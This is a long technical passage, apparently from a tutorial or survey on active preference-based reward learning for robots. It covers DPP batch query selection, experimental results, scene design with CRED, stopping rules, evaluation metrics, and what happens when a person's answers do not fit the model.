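A determinantal point process (DPP) is a probability distribution over subsets that favours subsets whose members differ from one another. Bıyık and colleagues use it to combine score and diversity in a single formula. For preference queries, the similarity between queries i and j is

Sᵢⱼ = exp(−|ψᵢ − ψⱼ|² / 2σ²),

which is 1 for identical queries and close to 0 for distant ones. The width σ sets how close two queries must be to count as similar. With qᵢ as the score of query i, the program builds a matrix with the entries

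Lᵢⱼ = qᵢ Sᵢⱼ qⱼ.

The probability of a batch is proportional to the determinant of the rows and columns of L that belong to it. For two queries, this is

LᵢᵢLⱼⱼ − Lᵢⱼ² = qᵢ² qⱼ² (1 − Sᵢⱼ²).

The first part rewards high scores, and the factor in brackets penalises similarity. With σ = 1, the example gives:

| Batch | Similarity S | 1 − S² | Determinant | Joint information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first and near-copy | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.016 | 0.76 bits |
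| first and different | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.070 | 0.86 bits |

The DPP thus favors the more varied batch by a factor of about 4.5. The distant query would beat the near-copy even if it scored only 0.24 bits. Raising the scores to a higher power gives informativeness more weight relative to variety. With q³ instead of q, the distant query needs at least 0.39 bits to win.

For larger batches, the determinant is the squared volume of a box-like shape with one edge per query. High scores lengthen the edges, and similar queries flatten the box. Finding the batch with the largest determinant is NP-hard, so the program builds the batch greedily, starting with the highest-scoring query and repeatedly adding whichever query increases the determinant most. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* also derives a method with a better worst-case guarantee, but uses the greedy method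 in its experiments because the other is much slower for large batches.

The width σ makes feature scaling important again. If σ were 0.1 in the example, the near-copy would count as completely different, and the DPP would pick the highest scores. The paper sets σ to the expected distance between the two nearest of k random points in a space where every feature runs from 0 to 1. This makes sense only if the actual features have roughly that range.

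Swapping A and B turns ψ into −ψ without changing the question, but the distance between the two can be large, as it is for (3, −3) and (−3, 3). A batch can therefore contain the same question twice with the options reversed, and none of these methods corrects this in its published formula. Clustering and elimination can avoid the problem by using the smaller of |ψᵢ − ψⱼ| and |ψᵢ + ψⱼ| as the distance. For the DPP, a second exponential with |ψᵢ + ψⱼ| can be added to the similarity, which keeps L a valid matrix.

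The determinant is only a proxy for joint information, and batches of ten may not need it. A program could build the batch one query at a time, always adding the query that most increases the joint information. With 200 candidates and 1,000 posterior samples, the tenth step takes the most computation, about 100 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. The submodularity result from *Asking Easy Questions* holds for a batch chosen before any answers arrive, though not for a loop that adapts to each answer. It guarantees at least 63% of the information in the best batch, apart from sampling error. The published comparisons do not include this method. It becomes impractical for batches much larger than ten, because the number of answer combinations doubles with each query.

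### Results of the batch experiments

*Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* compares the batch methods on five simulated tasks: the Fetch arm, driving, tossing, lunar landing and a swimming robot. For each task, the program used a pool of 500,000 queries and chose batches of ten by information gain. The experiments used 100 random reward vectors and simulated people who always answered correctly. Each run had 60 queries, or 90 for lunar landing, which has more features.

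The DPP learned fastest on every task except the lunar lander, where successive elimination did best. Successive elimination came second overall. Simulated annealing, which searched directly for the batch with the highest joint information, came third, with no more time than the slowest of the other methods. It was followed by boundary medoids, then medoids, then the plain top ten. The answers were error-free, which probably favoured diversity somewhat, since repeating a question is then useless.

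Query times fell sharply in both the 2018 and the 2024 experiments. The table gives average seconds per query:

| Task | Constructed one at a time, 2018 | Batch, 2018 | Constructed one at a time, 2024 | Batch, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 79 | 5–6 | 36 | about 3 |
| Tossing | 149 | about 4 | 46 | about 3 |
| Lunar lander | 177 | about 4 | 69 | about 3 |
| Swimmer | 189 | about 4 | 146 | about 3 |
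| Fetch | not tested | not tested | too slow to measure | 3–4 |

These figures overstate the benefit of batching itself, because the batch methods chose queries from a pool while the sequential method constructed them. The paper acknowledges this difference but argues that a sequential method would also be slow with a pool, since it would have to sample and score after every answer. At three seconds per query, a batch takes about 30 seconds. The simplest and most elaborate selection methods differ by less than half a second per query, so most of the 30 seconds must go into sampling and scoring. A sequential method that repeated this work for each query would save little time on the driving task compared with constructing the query.

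The person still waits about 30 seconds, but only once every ten questions. A smaller pool and fewer samples would shorten the wait further. Scoring 5,000 pairs with 100 samples takes one thousandth as much computation as scoring 500,000 pairs with 1,000 samples. For a linear reward with a few features, a sequential loop of that size should respond almost immediately. Batches are more useful when there are several annotators, or when each update takes a lot of computation because the reward model is large.

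Batching requires more questions to learn the same amount. This is clearest in an artificial system that Bıyık and Sadigh designed so that the controls equal the features, which makes the search for queries easy. In that system, choosing questions one at a time learned more per question than any batch method, and all the batch methods beat random questions. The sequential method did worse on the lunar lander and tossing tasks, but Bıyık and Sadigh attribute this to its optimiser getting stuck rather than to any advantage of batching.

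The 2024 paper also plots learning against computing time, and the DPP method is well ahead after four minutes. On the driving task, four minutes is enough for about 80 batch queries but only six or seven constructed ones. The gap would be smaller with real people, who need time to watch both trajectories. If each answer takes 20 seconds, a question takes about 23 seconds with batches and 56 without.

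In the user study, ten participants each answered 150 questions about driving and 150 about tossing. Judging by the behaviour of the optimised trajectories, about 70 answers were enough for sensible driving and about 100 for reasonable tossing. Most participants wanted similar driving, with two exceptions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the other accepted some collisions as near-misses to keep up speed. Tossing preferences varied more because participants could choose which basket to aim for. Some were unsure how to compare throws that landed between the baskets, so the posterior over their weights stayed wide.

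The study shows that batches can recover different people's preferences, but it had no comparison group, so it does not show how many extra questions batching requires. It also used successive elimination with volume removal. The DPP method did best in simulation, but neither of the papers that present it includes a user study of it.

### Changing the scene

The 2024 pools contained only trajectories from one fixed starting state per task, which made the computation easier but left only the robot's behaviour to choose. Sadigh's program could also choose the situation. CRED, the method in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, restores that choice by searching over scenes and generating purposeful trajectories in each.

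CRED generates trajectories using what the paper calls counterfactual reasoning. It draws weight vectors from the posterior and keeps a subset that point in very different directions. For each vector, it trains a policy as if those weights were the true ones, then runs the policy to get a trajectory. As with maximum regret, each trajectory is one that somebody with plausible weights would want, but CRED computes the information gain of every pair and keeps the pair with the highest.

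An outer search changes the scene, for example by replacing grass with gravel. The program can't compute a gradient for such changes, so it uses Bayesian optimisation. It fits a Gaussian process to the information gains of the scenes tried so far, and uses it to predict the gain of a new scene and the uncertainty of that prediction. It then tries the scene with the highest sum of predicted gain and a multiple of the uncertainty. Both trajectories in the final query take place in the same scene.

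The paper tests CRED with ten simulated users on two navigation tasks. In the first, a robot crosses a 15 × 15 grid of brick, gravel, sand and grass. It learns on variants of one map, and the paper tests the learned reward on three others. The 225 squares are too many for Bayesian optimisation, so the program searches a compressed representation of the maps instead. The second task is delivery routing, with training on a small artificial network of 12 streets and testing on OpenStreetMap data. The table shows how much less true reward the final policies earned in the test scenes than the best possible policy:

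| Method | Grid | Street map |
|---|---|---|
| Pool of random movements | 4.43% | 0.33% |
| Policy for the mean weights, with some random actions | 6.32% | 0.62% |
| The same policy, with scene design | 4.77% | 3.49% |
| Counterfactual trajectories, fixed scene | 4.54% | 1.72% |
| CRED (counterfactual trajectories and scene design) | 0.70% | 0.01% |

CRED came close to the optimal reward within 15 questions, while the random pool needed about 25 in the runs where it came that close. Neither of CRED's components, used alone, beat the random pool. The paper suggests that random movements do comparatively well because they don't have to reach the goal, so their features vary more. Trajectories that cross the same terrain to the same goal may offer few trade-offs to ask about, whatever weights produced them. Changing the terrain creates new trade-offs.

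The grid results are statistically significant, but the paper does not report significance for the street map, where even the random pool lost only a third of a percent. The paper gives no query times either. It lists the amount of training as a limitation, because the program must train a new policy for each sampled weight vector in every scene it tries. For instance, with ten weight vectors and 20 scenes, the program would train 200 policies before asking one question. This is feasible on a small grid but could bring back the long waits that batching was meant to avoid.

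CRED also assumes that a person's weights are the same in every scene. The simulated users were built that way, but real people might weigh speed against clearance differently in a hospital corridor than in an empty warehouse. A program that combined their answers from both places would then learn compromise weights that fit neither.

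## Deciding when to stop and testing what was learned

Each question takes some of the person's time, and new questions tend to yield less information as the posterior narrows. The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of questions, but some people's weights are well estimated after ten answers while others' are still uncertain after thirty.

### Weighing each question against its cost

In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues propose a stopping rule that depends on the posterior. The designer gives every query Q a cost c(Q), and the program computes

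r = max over Q of [information gain of Q − c(Q)].

If r is negative, the program stops. Otherwise it asks the query with the highest net value. The cost can represent the time an answer takes, the number of similar questions the person has already seen, or how hard the options are to interpret.

They tested two cost functions. One is a constant, ε, which simply sets a price per question. The other is the discount mentioned earlier for pairs that differ mainly in one feature:

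c(Q) = ε − (largest |ψⱼ|) + (second largest |ψⱼ|).

For ψ = (4, −1) this is ε − 3, and for (3, −3) it is ε. A discount of 3 is large, because a pairwise answer can yield at most one bit. The discount also makes ε hard to set. If the largest discount in the pool is 3, the rule never stops with ε below 3 and stops immediately with ε above 4, so a value tuned on one pool may be useless on another.

To choose ε, the researchers simulated 100 users and found where each user's alignment metric first stayed within a band of 0.02 for three questions in a row. They then averaged the ε values that would have ended the sessions at those points. They tested the rule on 100 new simulated users for each of four tasks. With either cost function, it ended sessions near the point where the cumulative net value (total information minus total cost) was highest.

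That result is less impressive than it sounds. If the gains fall steadily, the running total of gain minus cost rises until the gain drops below the cost and falls afterwards, so the rule must stop at the peak. The test compares only stopping points along one sequence of questions, so it leaves out plans that decide whether to continue after seeing the next answer.

### Why the rule can stop too early

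The paper states as a theorem that the program should stop if and only if r is negative. It is right that the program should continue if r is positive, because asking one more question and then stopping is better than stopping now. But it is false that the program should always stop if r is negative.

Suppose there are two hypotheses about the person, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The program has one question, which it can repeat, and the person answers it correctly 90% of the time. Each time the program asks the question, it incurs a penalty of 0.25 bits.

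| Situation | Probability | Posterior | Gain from asking | Net of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.211 | −0.039 |
| After the expected answer | 0.82 | 0.988 and 0.012 | 0.030 | −0.220 |
| After the surprising answer | 0.18 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.531 | +0.281 |

The rule stops at once, because −0.039 is negative. But the program could ask once, and ask again only if the first answer is surprising. The expected net value of that plan is −0.039 + 0.18 × 0.281, or about +0.012 bits. (After a surprising answer and one more question, the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 again, in one order or the other. Repeating the plan from there raises its value to 0.014.)

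In their appendix, Bıyık and colleagues give a proof that covers any fixed number of further questions. They write the total information as a sum of what each question yields given the earlier answers, then replace each term with what that question would yield if asked now. By submodularity, this never makes the sum smaller. In the example, the second question yields 0.12 bits on average, less than the 0.211 of the first. Asking both regardless of the first answer has a net value of −0.17 bits, so the proof is correct for that plan.

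The better plan asks a second question only 18% of the time, when the question is worth more than it costs. The proof leaves out such plans because it assumes that the program commits to all its further questions before seeing any answers.

The parts of this objection appear in published work. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) shows that information gain is not submodular in general, but is under certain conditional independence assumptions. The independence holds here because, in the response model, each answer depends only on its own query and the weights. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (2021) adds that submodularity holds only while the answers are unobserved. The 2020 journal paper by Bıyık and colleagues withdraws the guarantee for greedy selection for this reason but keeps the stopping theorem and its proof, as does Bıyık's thesis.

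*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a chapter on optimal stopping, gives a condition under which looking one step ahead is enough to decide when to stop. The problem must be monotone, which means that once the one-step criterion for stopping is met, it stays met whatever happens next. A surprising answer violates this condition by making another query worthwhile after the criterion has been met.

The mistake in this example is small and occurs only for costs between 0.211 and 0.260 bits, but it can be larger. Suppose a prior based on earlier users gives probability 0.9 to one common set of weights and spreads the rest evenly over 1,024 unusual ones. Answers are free of error, the program can ask any yes-or-no question, and each question has a cost of 0.6 bits. The best first question is whether the person has the common weights. It yields 0.47 bits, which is less than its cost, so the program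 stops under the rule. But if the answer is no, ten more questions yield one bit each, for a net gain of 4 bits. Asking the first question is therefore worth 0.47 − 0.6 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.27 bits on average. People with unusual preferences lose most when the program skips it.

Looking two questions ahead before stopping partly solves the problem. For each promising query and each possible answer, the program reweights its samples, finds the best net value for the next question and counts it if it is positive. This fixes the first example but not the second, where the net value becomes positive only over a longer run of questions. Requiring a minimum number of questions is a crude but sensible addition.

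### Pricing questions in reward

It is hard to say how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth. An alternative is to measure how much a question is expected to improve the robot's behaviour. For a linear reward this is

Σ over answers q of P(q) · max over ξ of w̄_q·φ(ξ) − max over ξ of w̄·φ(ξ),

where w̄ is the mean of the current samples and w̄_q is the mean after answer q. Take the three movements from the earlier example: fast (6, 0), middling (4, 4) and careful (1, 6). With four equally likely candidates, careful has the highest expected reward, 4.15. After the query (3, −3), the program would choose fast if the answer is A and careful if it is B, and the expected reward rises to 5.08. The question is thus worth 0.93 units of reward. As with maximum regret, every question is worth zero once only (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) remain.

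In *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences*, Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh (2023) use this idea to decide when a working robot should interrupt a person. The robot has learned in advance how valuable each action is under many possible tasks. It asks the person to compare two possible next actions only when the expected improvement exceeds a threshold. In simulated driving, the robot scored higher with fewer questions than when it asked at random or whenever it was uncertain.

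The formula printed by Myers and colleagues puts the maximum inside the average over tasks instead of outside it. In that order the terms cancel and every question has a value of zero, so an implementation should follow their verbal description, which is correct. The calculation also assumes that no more questions will follow, as they acknowledge, so it can undervalue a first question, as the rule in bits does. This matters less for a robot that reconsiders at every step than for a program that ends the session permanently.

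### Comparing learned weights with the truth

Stopping rules rely on the program's own posterior, which can be narrow and wrong. In simulation, the designer can compare it with the true weights, w*. The alignment metric from the experiments above does this:

m = (1/M) Σ (w*·wᵢ) / (|w*| |wᵢ|).

The measure m equals 1 if every sample points in the true direction, and spread among the samples lowers it. For example, if w* is (0, 1) and the samples are split evenly between (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8), their mean points in exactly the right direction but m is only 0.8. We can't calculate m for a real person because there is no w* to put into the formula.

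Even in simulation, the angle between two weight vectors is an imperfect guide to whether they produce the same behaviour. The vectors (0, 1) and (−0.6, 0.8) are 37 degrees apart, but careful is the best of the three movements under both, as it is whenever the weight on clearance is positive and more than 1.5 times the weight on speed. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.53, 0.85) are only 5 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.996, but middling is best under the first and careful is best under the second.

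Regret measures what such differences cost. It is the true reward of the best trajectory, ξ*, minus the true reward of the trajectory ξ̂ that is best under the learned weights ŵ. If the true weights are (0.6, 0.8), choosing careful instead of middling loses only 0.2 out of 5.6. In general,

regret ≤ (w* − ŵ)·(φ(ξ*) − φ(ξ̂)),

because ξ̂ scores at least as well as ξ* under ŵ. A small error in the weights can therefore cost a lot only when the trajectories differ greatly in their features, which is a good reason to measure regret in the scenes where the robot will work. High regret can also come from a planner that failed to find the best trajectory. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* mentions this problem as a reason to compare reward functions directly.

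### Testing on a real person's answers

With real people, the most practical test is to predict answers that the program has not learned from. The program averages the predicted probability of each option over its samples and compares the result with the person's choice. Accuracy is the share of answers for which the program gave the chosen option a probability above 50%. This measure is easy to understand, but it ignores how confident the predictions were.

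Log-likelihood takes confidence into account by averaging log₂ of the probability that the program gave to the actual answer. Guessing 50% every time scores −1. The table shows three programs that are right 90% of the time, each with a different level of confidence:

| Probability given to the favoured option | Accuracy | Log-likelihood per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 90% | −0.80 bits |
| 0.90 | 90% | −0.47 bits |
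| 0.99 | 90% | −0.68 bits |

Only the second program is calibrated, meaning its predictions come true as often as their probabilities imply. Calibration can be checked by grouping the predictions by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence with the share that came true. A program like the first probably has badly scaled features or too low a rationality coefficient, while one like the third models the person as more consistent than they are. Neither problem affects accuracy here, but both distort the choice of questions.

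The test queries should be random. Deliberate selection does not bias the posterior, but it does affect measured accuracy, which is an average over the test queries. Active selection favours queries whose answers the program cannot predict, so a program that predicts 95% of random queries correctly might get only half of the queries it selects right. Two acquisition functions would also produce two different tests, so their scores could not be compared. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* similarly uses random queries when comparing reward models, to avoid bias from query selection.

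The random pairs should come from the robot's future working environment, for the same reason as the queries in the log-likelihood version of *A Generalized Acquisition Function*. Some random pairs of good trajectories are also worth testing separately, because a planner searches for the trajectory with the highest reward it can find, and a pool of random movements may contain nothing like it.

Test questions also take up the person's time. One solution is to mix random questions into the session and record a prediction before each answer. The program can then use each answer both to test the prediction and to learn the weights. With 30 test answers and 80% accuracy, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, so small differences between methods for a single person may be due to chance.

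### Showing people the result

The most direct test is to optimise a trajectory for the learned weights and ask the person to compare it with an alternative, such as one from a competing method. The 2019 user studies did this for driving and tossing. The person should not know which method produced which trajectory, and the order should be random. With 15 participants, at least 12 must prefer the same method to reach p < 0.05 in a two-sided sign test. A comparison can't show whether both trajectories are poor, so it also helps to ask whether the robot did what the person wanted.

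This test is more demanding in new scenes. In the DemPref user study, Bıyık and colleagues trained the robot in one variant of the task and showed people its behaviour in others. In one test scene, the obstacle was closer to the robot than in training, which exposed an excessive caution, learned from demonstrations, that the training scene alone could have hidden.

### Choosing a trajectory from the posterior

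For a linear reward, the expected reward of a trajectory is w̄·φ(ξ), where w̄ is the mean of the sampled weights, so maximising it takes one planning run however many samples there are. Averaging the actions instead of the weights is risky. If half the samples favour passing an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average action leads straight into it. Myers and colleagues average the values of the actions when there are only a few actions to choose from, but average the actions themselves when these are continuous, which carries this risk.

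The mean can also hide a small chance of a bad outcome. After answer A to the first query, the four candidates have probabilities of 0.70, 0.26, 0.03 and 0.01, and the three movements compare as follows:

| Movement | Expected reward | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast | **5.07** | −3.6 | 7.8 |
| middling | 4.38 | 0.8 | **3.4** |
| careful | 2.35 | **1.0** | 5.0 |

Each criterion leads to a different choice of movement. The fast movement has the highest expected reward, although it would be a poor choice for someone who dislikes speed. The careful movement has the highest minimum reward, but it is the worst of the three for the candidate with a probability of 0.70. The minimum reward also depends on where each feature's zero is. Adding 5 to every clearance value doesn't change any preference between trajectories, but it gives the middling movement the highest minimum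 reward.

Regret does not have that problem, because it compares trajectories under the same weights. Minimising the largest regret favours the middling trajectory, which is never far from the best. But this requires a planning run for every sample, and a single extreme sample can determine the result. With 1,000 samples, averaging the worst 5% of regrets for each trajectory is more stable than using the largest.

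For most tasks the mean is a reasonable default, but a regret criterion is better when some mistakes would be dangerous. If the two give different results and the person is still available, it may be better to ask another question. In the example, having the person compare fast with middling would raise the expected reward from 5.07 to 5.54.

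## When the person's answers do not fit the model

Bayes' rule only compares the weight vectors in the model with one another. Suppose one vector gives each of the person's answers a probability of 0.55, and its nearest rival gives each a probability of 0.50. Neither predicts much better than a coin toss. But each answer multiplies the odds in favor of the first vector by 1.1, which compounds to a factor of about 13,800 after 100 answers. The posterior can therefore be narrow even when no weight vector fits the answers well.

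Stricter assumptions about the person make the posterior narrower still. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), a more restrictive model of the feedback reduces the error that the program can measure but increases the error that it can't. The unmeasured error can be large in theory, since *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small mistakes in the model of the person can cause large mistakes in the learned reward. But in that paper's experiments, which used demonstrations instead of comparisons, the reward error consistently fell as the model came closer to people's real behaviour.

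### A feature that matters is missing

Suppose the person who works beside the robot arm also dislikes motor noise, which no feature measures. Their true weights are 0.5 for speed, 0.4 for clearance and −0.7 for noise. In the pool of trajectories, each extra unit of speed brings one extra unit of noise. The true reward difference for any query is then

0.5ψ₁ + 0.4ψ₂ − 0.7ψ₁ = −0.2ψ₁ + 0.4ψ₂,

where ψ₁ and ψ₂ are the differences in speed and clearance. The program learns that the person dislikes speed, although they like it. It also predicts every answer as well as the true weights would, so no test on this pool can reveal the mistake.

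The mistake appears when the correlation between speed and noise changes. On an arm with a quieter motor, a trajectory that is faster by 4 might be louder by only 1. The person prefers it by 4 × 0.5 − 0.7 = 1.3 and picks it 79% of the time, while the program predicts 31%. If speed and noise are only partly correlated in the original pool, the mistake shows up earlier. The part of the noise that speed can't explain makes the person's answers look inconsistent, and the wrongly predicted answers cluster in pairs with unusually loud or quiet trajectories.

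If the designer can work out what is missing, they can add it as a feature. The old answers remain useful if the program stored the trajectories as well as their feature differences, because it can then compute the new feature for each trajectory and sample the posterior again. The program still needs to ask some new questions in which speed and noise vary separately.

Often nobody knows which feature is missing. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) adds a feature that a neural network learns from the person's answers. In the paper's driving simulation, the four hand-coded features covered staying in lane, keeping speed, heading and avoiding collisions. The network takes the car's sideways position, heading, speed and distance to the other car as inputs, has one hidden layer of 100 units, and outputs one number between −1 and 1. The reward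 is still a weighted sum, now of five features instead of four.

Training takes place after the questions have ended. The program computes the probability of each answer from the full reward, using the logistic model, and adjusts the network to make the recorded answers more probable. It updates the reward weights only every 20 passes through the data, since the earlier queries have already given reasonable values for four of them. (The printed loss function has a sign error that would penalise correct predictions whenever the person picked A, so an implementation should use the standard cross-entropy.)

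Fifteen drivers each answered 100 actively chosen questions, 70 for training the network and 30 for choosing among 40 training runs. On 75 separate test questions, adding the learned feature improved accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. It helped least where the hand-coded features already predicted well. With the hand-coded features alone, the best trajectories were almost identical for nearly all drivers. Adding the learned feature made them differ from driver to driver.

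A learned feature can only use the measurements it receives. One participant's feature gave the same value in front of the other car as behind it, because the network received the distance but not the direction. After the researchers added direction as an input, the feature showed that this person preferred to be in front. The queries were also chosen using only the hand-coded features, so pairs that would have revealed the missing feature came up only by chance. A hundred answers is also a lot to ask of one person.

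Sometimes the features are right and only the linear form is wrong. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) simulated assistive-robot users with non-linear rewards. A linear model's error on new comparisons levelled off above 10%, while a Gaussian process kept improving. An error that stops falling as answers accumulate is a useful sign of misfit. A Gaussian process would not have helped with the motor noise, though, because its only inputs would still have been speed and clearance.

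### One slip can rule out the truth

Suppose the true weights are (1, 0) and the person mistakenly picks B in the first example query, ψ = (3, −3). With a rationality coefficient β of 1, this happens about once in 20 such queries. The table shows the posterior after this mistake when the program assumes the correct β and when it assumes β = 3.

| Reward weights w | Posterior with β = 1 | Posterior with β = 3 |
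|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the truth | 0.02 | 0.00004 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| (0, 1) | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | 0.37 | 0.35 |

With β = 3, the true weights have a probability of about 1 in 23,000, so a thousand posterior samples will very likely not include them. The program then scores its next questions as if those weights were impossible. It estimates that repeating the query would gain only 0.08 bits, so it asks the person to compare two trajectories with equal clearance, ψ = (4, 0), for an estimated gain of 0.64 bits. The person correctly picks the faster one, which raises the probability of (0.6, 0.8) to 0.63 but that of the true weights to only about 1 in 11,000. Five correct answers to the original question would put the true weights back ahead of (0.6, 0.8), but the program is unlikely to ask it again because its estimated gain is so low.

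If β overstates how reliably the person answers, the damage is usually smaller when w can lie anywhere in the unit ball than when its length is fixed, because the samples of w can get shorter to compensate. If most samples lie well inside the ball, β is probably too high. If they lie close to its surface, β is probably too low or the features are scaled too small. Programs that fix the length of w need to adjust β explicitly.

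One way to do this is to treat β as another unknown. Park and Collins put a normal prior on its logarithm and infer it together with the reward. Even a crude version helps. If the program gives β = 1 and β = 3 equal prior probability, the true reward has a probability of 0.9% after the slip instead of 0.004%, which is enough for it to appear in a few samples out of a thousand.

A value of β measured on one kind of question may not carry over to another. In a small pilot study of driving preferences, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance* (Basu, 2019) estimated an average β of 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 for comparisons followed by the question of which feature had mattered most. The follow-up may have made people think harder, but the program had also chosen easier pairs, which differed in only a few features. Basu then tested what happens when the program misjudges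 how reliably simulated people answer the follow-up. When they answered almost at random, performance fell to roughly that of comparisons alone, so a cautious setting lost little.

A more realistic response model does not always help. Basu's simulated users could also decline the follow-up when they were unsure. In a test with one set of true weights, this option raised the posterior probability of those weights after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016. When the program also modelled how users decline and accounted for it in choosing questions, the probability fell to 0.003. Basu suspects that the model interacted badly with volume removal, which is plausible given that criterion's other problems.

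All this assumes that people err at random around their true preference. If they err systematically, no value of β is right. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared inference from several kinds of biased demonstrator, with and without knowledge of the bias. Wrongly assuming the standard noisy-rational model harmed inference far more than the biases themselves did.

### Preferences that change

Suppose a person wants only speed when they are in a hurry and only clearance otherwise. Their weights are (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half. They answer A about as often as B to the query (3, −3), and a program that assumes fixed weights will settle on something like (0.7, 0.7). Of the three movements in the earlier examples, it would choose the middle one, which earns 4 in either mood, while the right movement for each mood would earn 6. The program would have trouble detecting this mistake,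 because the person's answers resemble those of someone who wants a balance of speed and clearance and answers noisily.

People's answers can also change because they are still learning what they like. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019), a program observed five choices by a simulated person who was learning which options gave high rewards, and inferred those rewards by Metropolis-Hastings. When it assumed that the person already knew the rewards, its posterior was worse than its prior for three of the five ways of learning tested. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) found that when the model ignored a person's learning, the probability of the true reward barely rose from its initial 4%. Starting with a few practice questions and discarding the answers is an easy precaution.

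Basu models moods directly. Each mood has its own weight vector, and what has just happened affects the next mood. In her example, a passenger is content to let another car merge, becomes frustrated when it then drives slowly, and next time wants to overtake. With two moods, the probability of an answer is

P(y | ψ) = m / (1 + exp(−y w₁·ψ)) + (1 − m) / (1 + exp(−y w₂·ψ)),

where m is the probability of the first mood. It depends on the features of the preceding stretch of driving, through a second set of weights that the program also has to learn.

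Basu links the comparisons because separate ones would not show what causes a change of mood. Each query opens with a short drive meant to set the mood. The person chooses between two continuations of that drive, and then between two continuations of the one they picked.

The posterior is no longer log-concave, because the likelihood of each answer is now a sum of two logistic curves. Suppose the two moods are equally likely and the person picks the slower trajectory in the query (4, 0). The weight pair w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1) gives this answer a probability of ½(0.018 + 0.5) = 0.26, and swapping the two vectors gives the same value. Halfway between these pairs, both moods have the weights (0.5, 0.5), and the probability is only 0.12. A log-concave function can't dip between two equal values like this, and the dip leaves separate peaks on either side.

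Basu therefore uses Metropolis-Hastings, which does not require log-concavity, although a chain can still get stuck on one peak. Reversing the two moods causes another problem, called label switching. If the samples include both orders, the average of w₁ mixes the two moods and is meaningless. Basu imposes an order on the weights that govern mood changes, but reports that this didn't fully solve the problem and that those weights converged slowly.

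The model needs many answers. With error-free simulated people and 600 linked queries, the alignment metric reached 0.84 and 0.74 for the two moods under active selection, compared with 0.85 and 0.62 under random selection. In a study with ten people, participants preferred the trajectories from their learned weights to those from altered or random weights. But each person's two weight vectors were almost the same, with average rewards 6% to 12% apart, and ratings did not depend significantly on mood. Either the simulator didn't frustrate anyone, or there were too few questions to separate two kinds of legal driving. The method works in simulation, but the study with people doesn't show that it captured real changes of mood.

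If the designer knows what the preference depends on, such as whether the arm is working in a corridor or a warehouse, it is much simpler to record that context and learn separate weights for each. If the preference drifts gradually, the program can discount old answers by raising each likelihood factor to a power that shrinks with age. With a discount of 5% per answer, an answer from 20 questions ago counts for 36% of a new one. The posterior stays log-concave, but it also stays wider because old answers keep losing weight.

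### Answers that consider only some features

A person with the weights (0.6, 0.8) should pick A in the query (3, −3) only 35% of the time. If they watch the speed and don't notice the clearance, they pick A 86% of the time. Repeating the query does not average out this error, because they pick A at the same rate each time. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a similar problem with shoppers. If they can't judge a cheap product on its merits, a program that doesn't account for this will infer that they value flashy packaging.

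*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) deals with inattention both in the demonstrations that form the prior and in the comparisons that follow. Someone guiding a robot arm that carries coffee may keep it away from a laptop but forget about the person at the table. The usual prior then puts high probability on the wrong weight for distance from the person, and the first questions go toward correcting that error.

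Their method sorts the features into three groups. An earlier method by Merker and colleagues detects poorly taught features from the variance in the demonstrations. A language model judges which features are irrelevant to the task, voting ten times on each. The rest count as well taught. The program then draws samples from the usual demonstration-based posterior, fits a normal distribution to them, and edits it:

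- For well-taught features, it keeps the fitted means and covariances.
- For poorly taught features, it discards them and makes the prior flat.
- For irrelevant features, it sets the mean to zero with a small variance, which is smaller the more the votes agree.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about the poorly taught features. Information gain is therefore higher for pairs that differ in those features, so no new acquisition function is needed.

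The other part of the method is an explanation shown with each query, which names the uncertain feature and asks the person to focus on it. The response model changes to match. Each feature gets its own rationality coefficient,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βⱼ wⱼ ψⱼ)),

with βⱼ set to zero for every feature that the explanation leaves out.

The simulations used a Jaco arm carrying either a utensil near a stove or a cup near a laptop. Each scene had four relevant features and four distracting objects. The researchers tried every choice of one or two poorly taught features, 20 settings in all, with ten simulated demonstrations and five random seeds each. They measured the true reward of the 20 test trajectories that the learned weights ranked highest. The baseline started from the same demonstrations and chose queries by ordinary information gain.

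| Comparison with the baseline | Improvement |
|---|---|
| Average over all settings, 5 queries | 13.0% |
| Average over all settings, 10 queries | 11.3% |
| Largest in any setting (4 queries) | 30.8% |

The 30.8% figure is the best result across 20 settings and many query counts, so the averages are a better guide. Pulling only the irrelevant weights towards zero helped less than the full method. A fitted normal distribution with no edits did worse than the baseline, so the gain must come from the edits. When the program wrongly classed a well-taught feature as poorly taught, it discarded good information and performed worse at the start.

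Explanations had mixed effects in simulation. When one feature was poorly taught, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined. Answers about a single feature show whether the person wants more or less of it, but not how much of the others they would give up for it. Because the weights had to stay within the unit ball, the other weights shrank as that feature's weight grew. When two features were poorly taught, explanations made little difference to the new method, while the baseline with explanations levelled off below the baseline without them.

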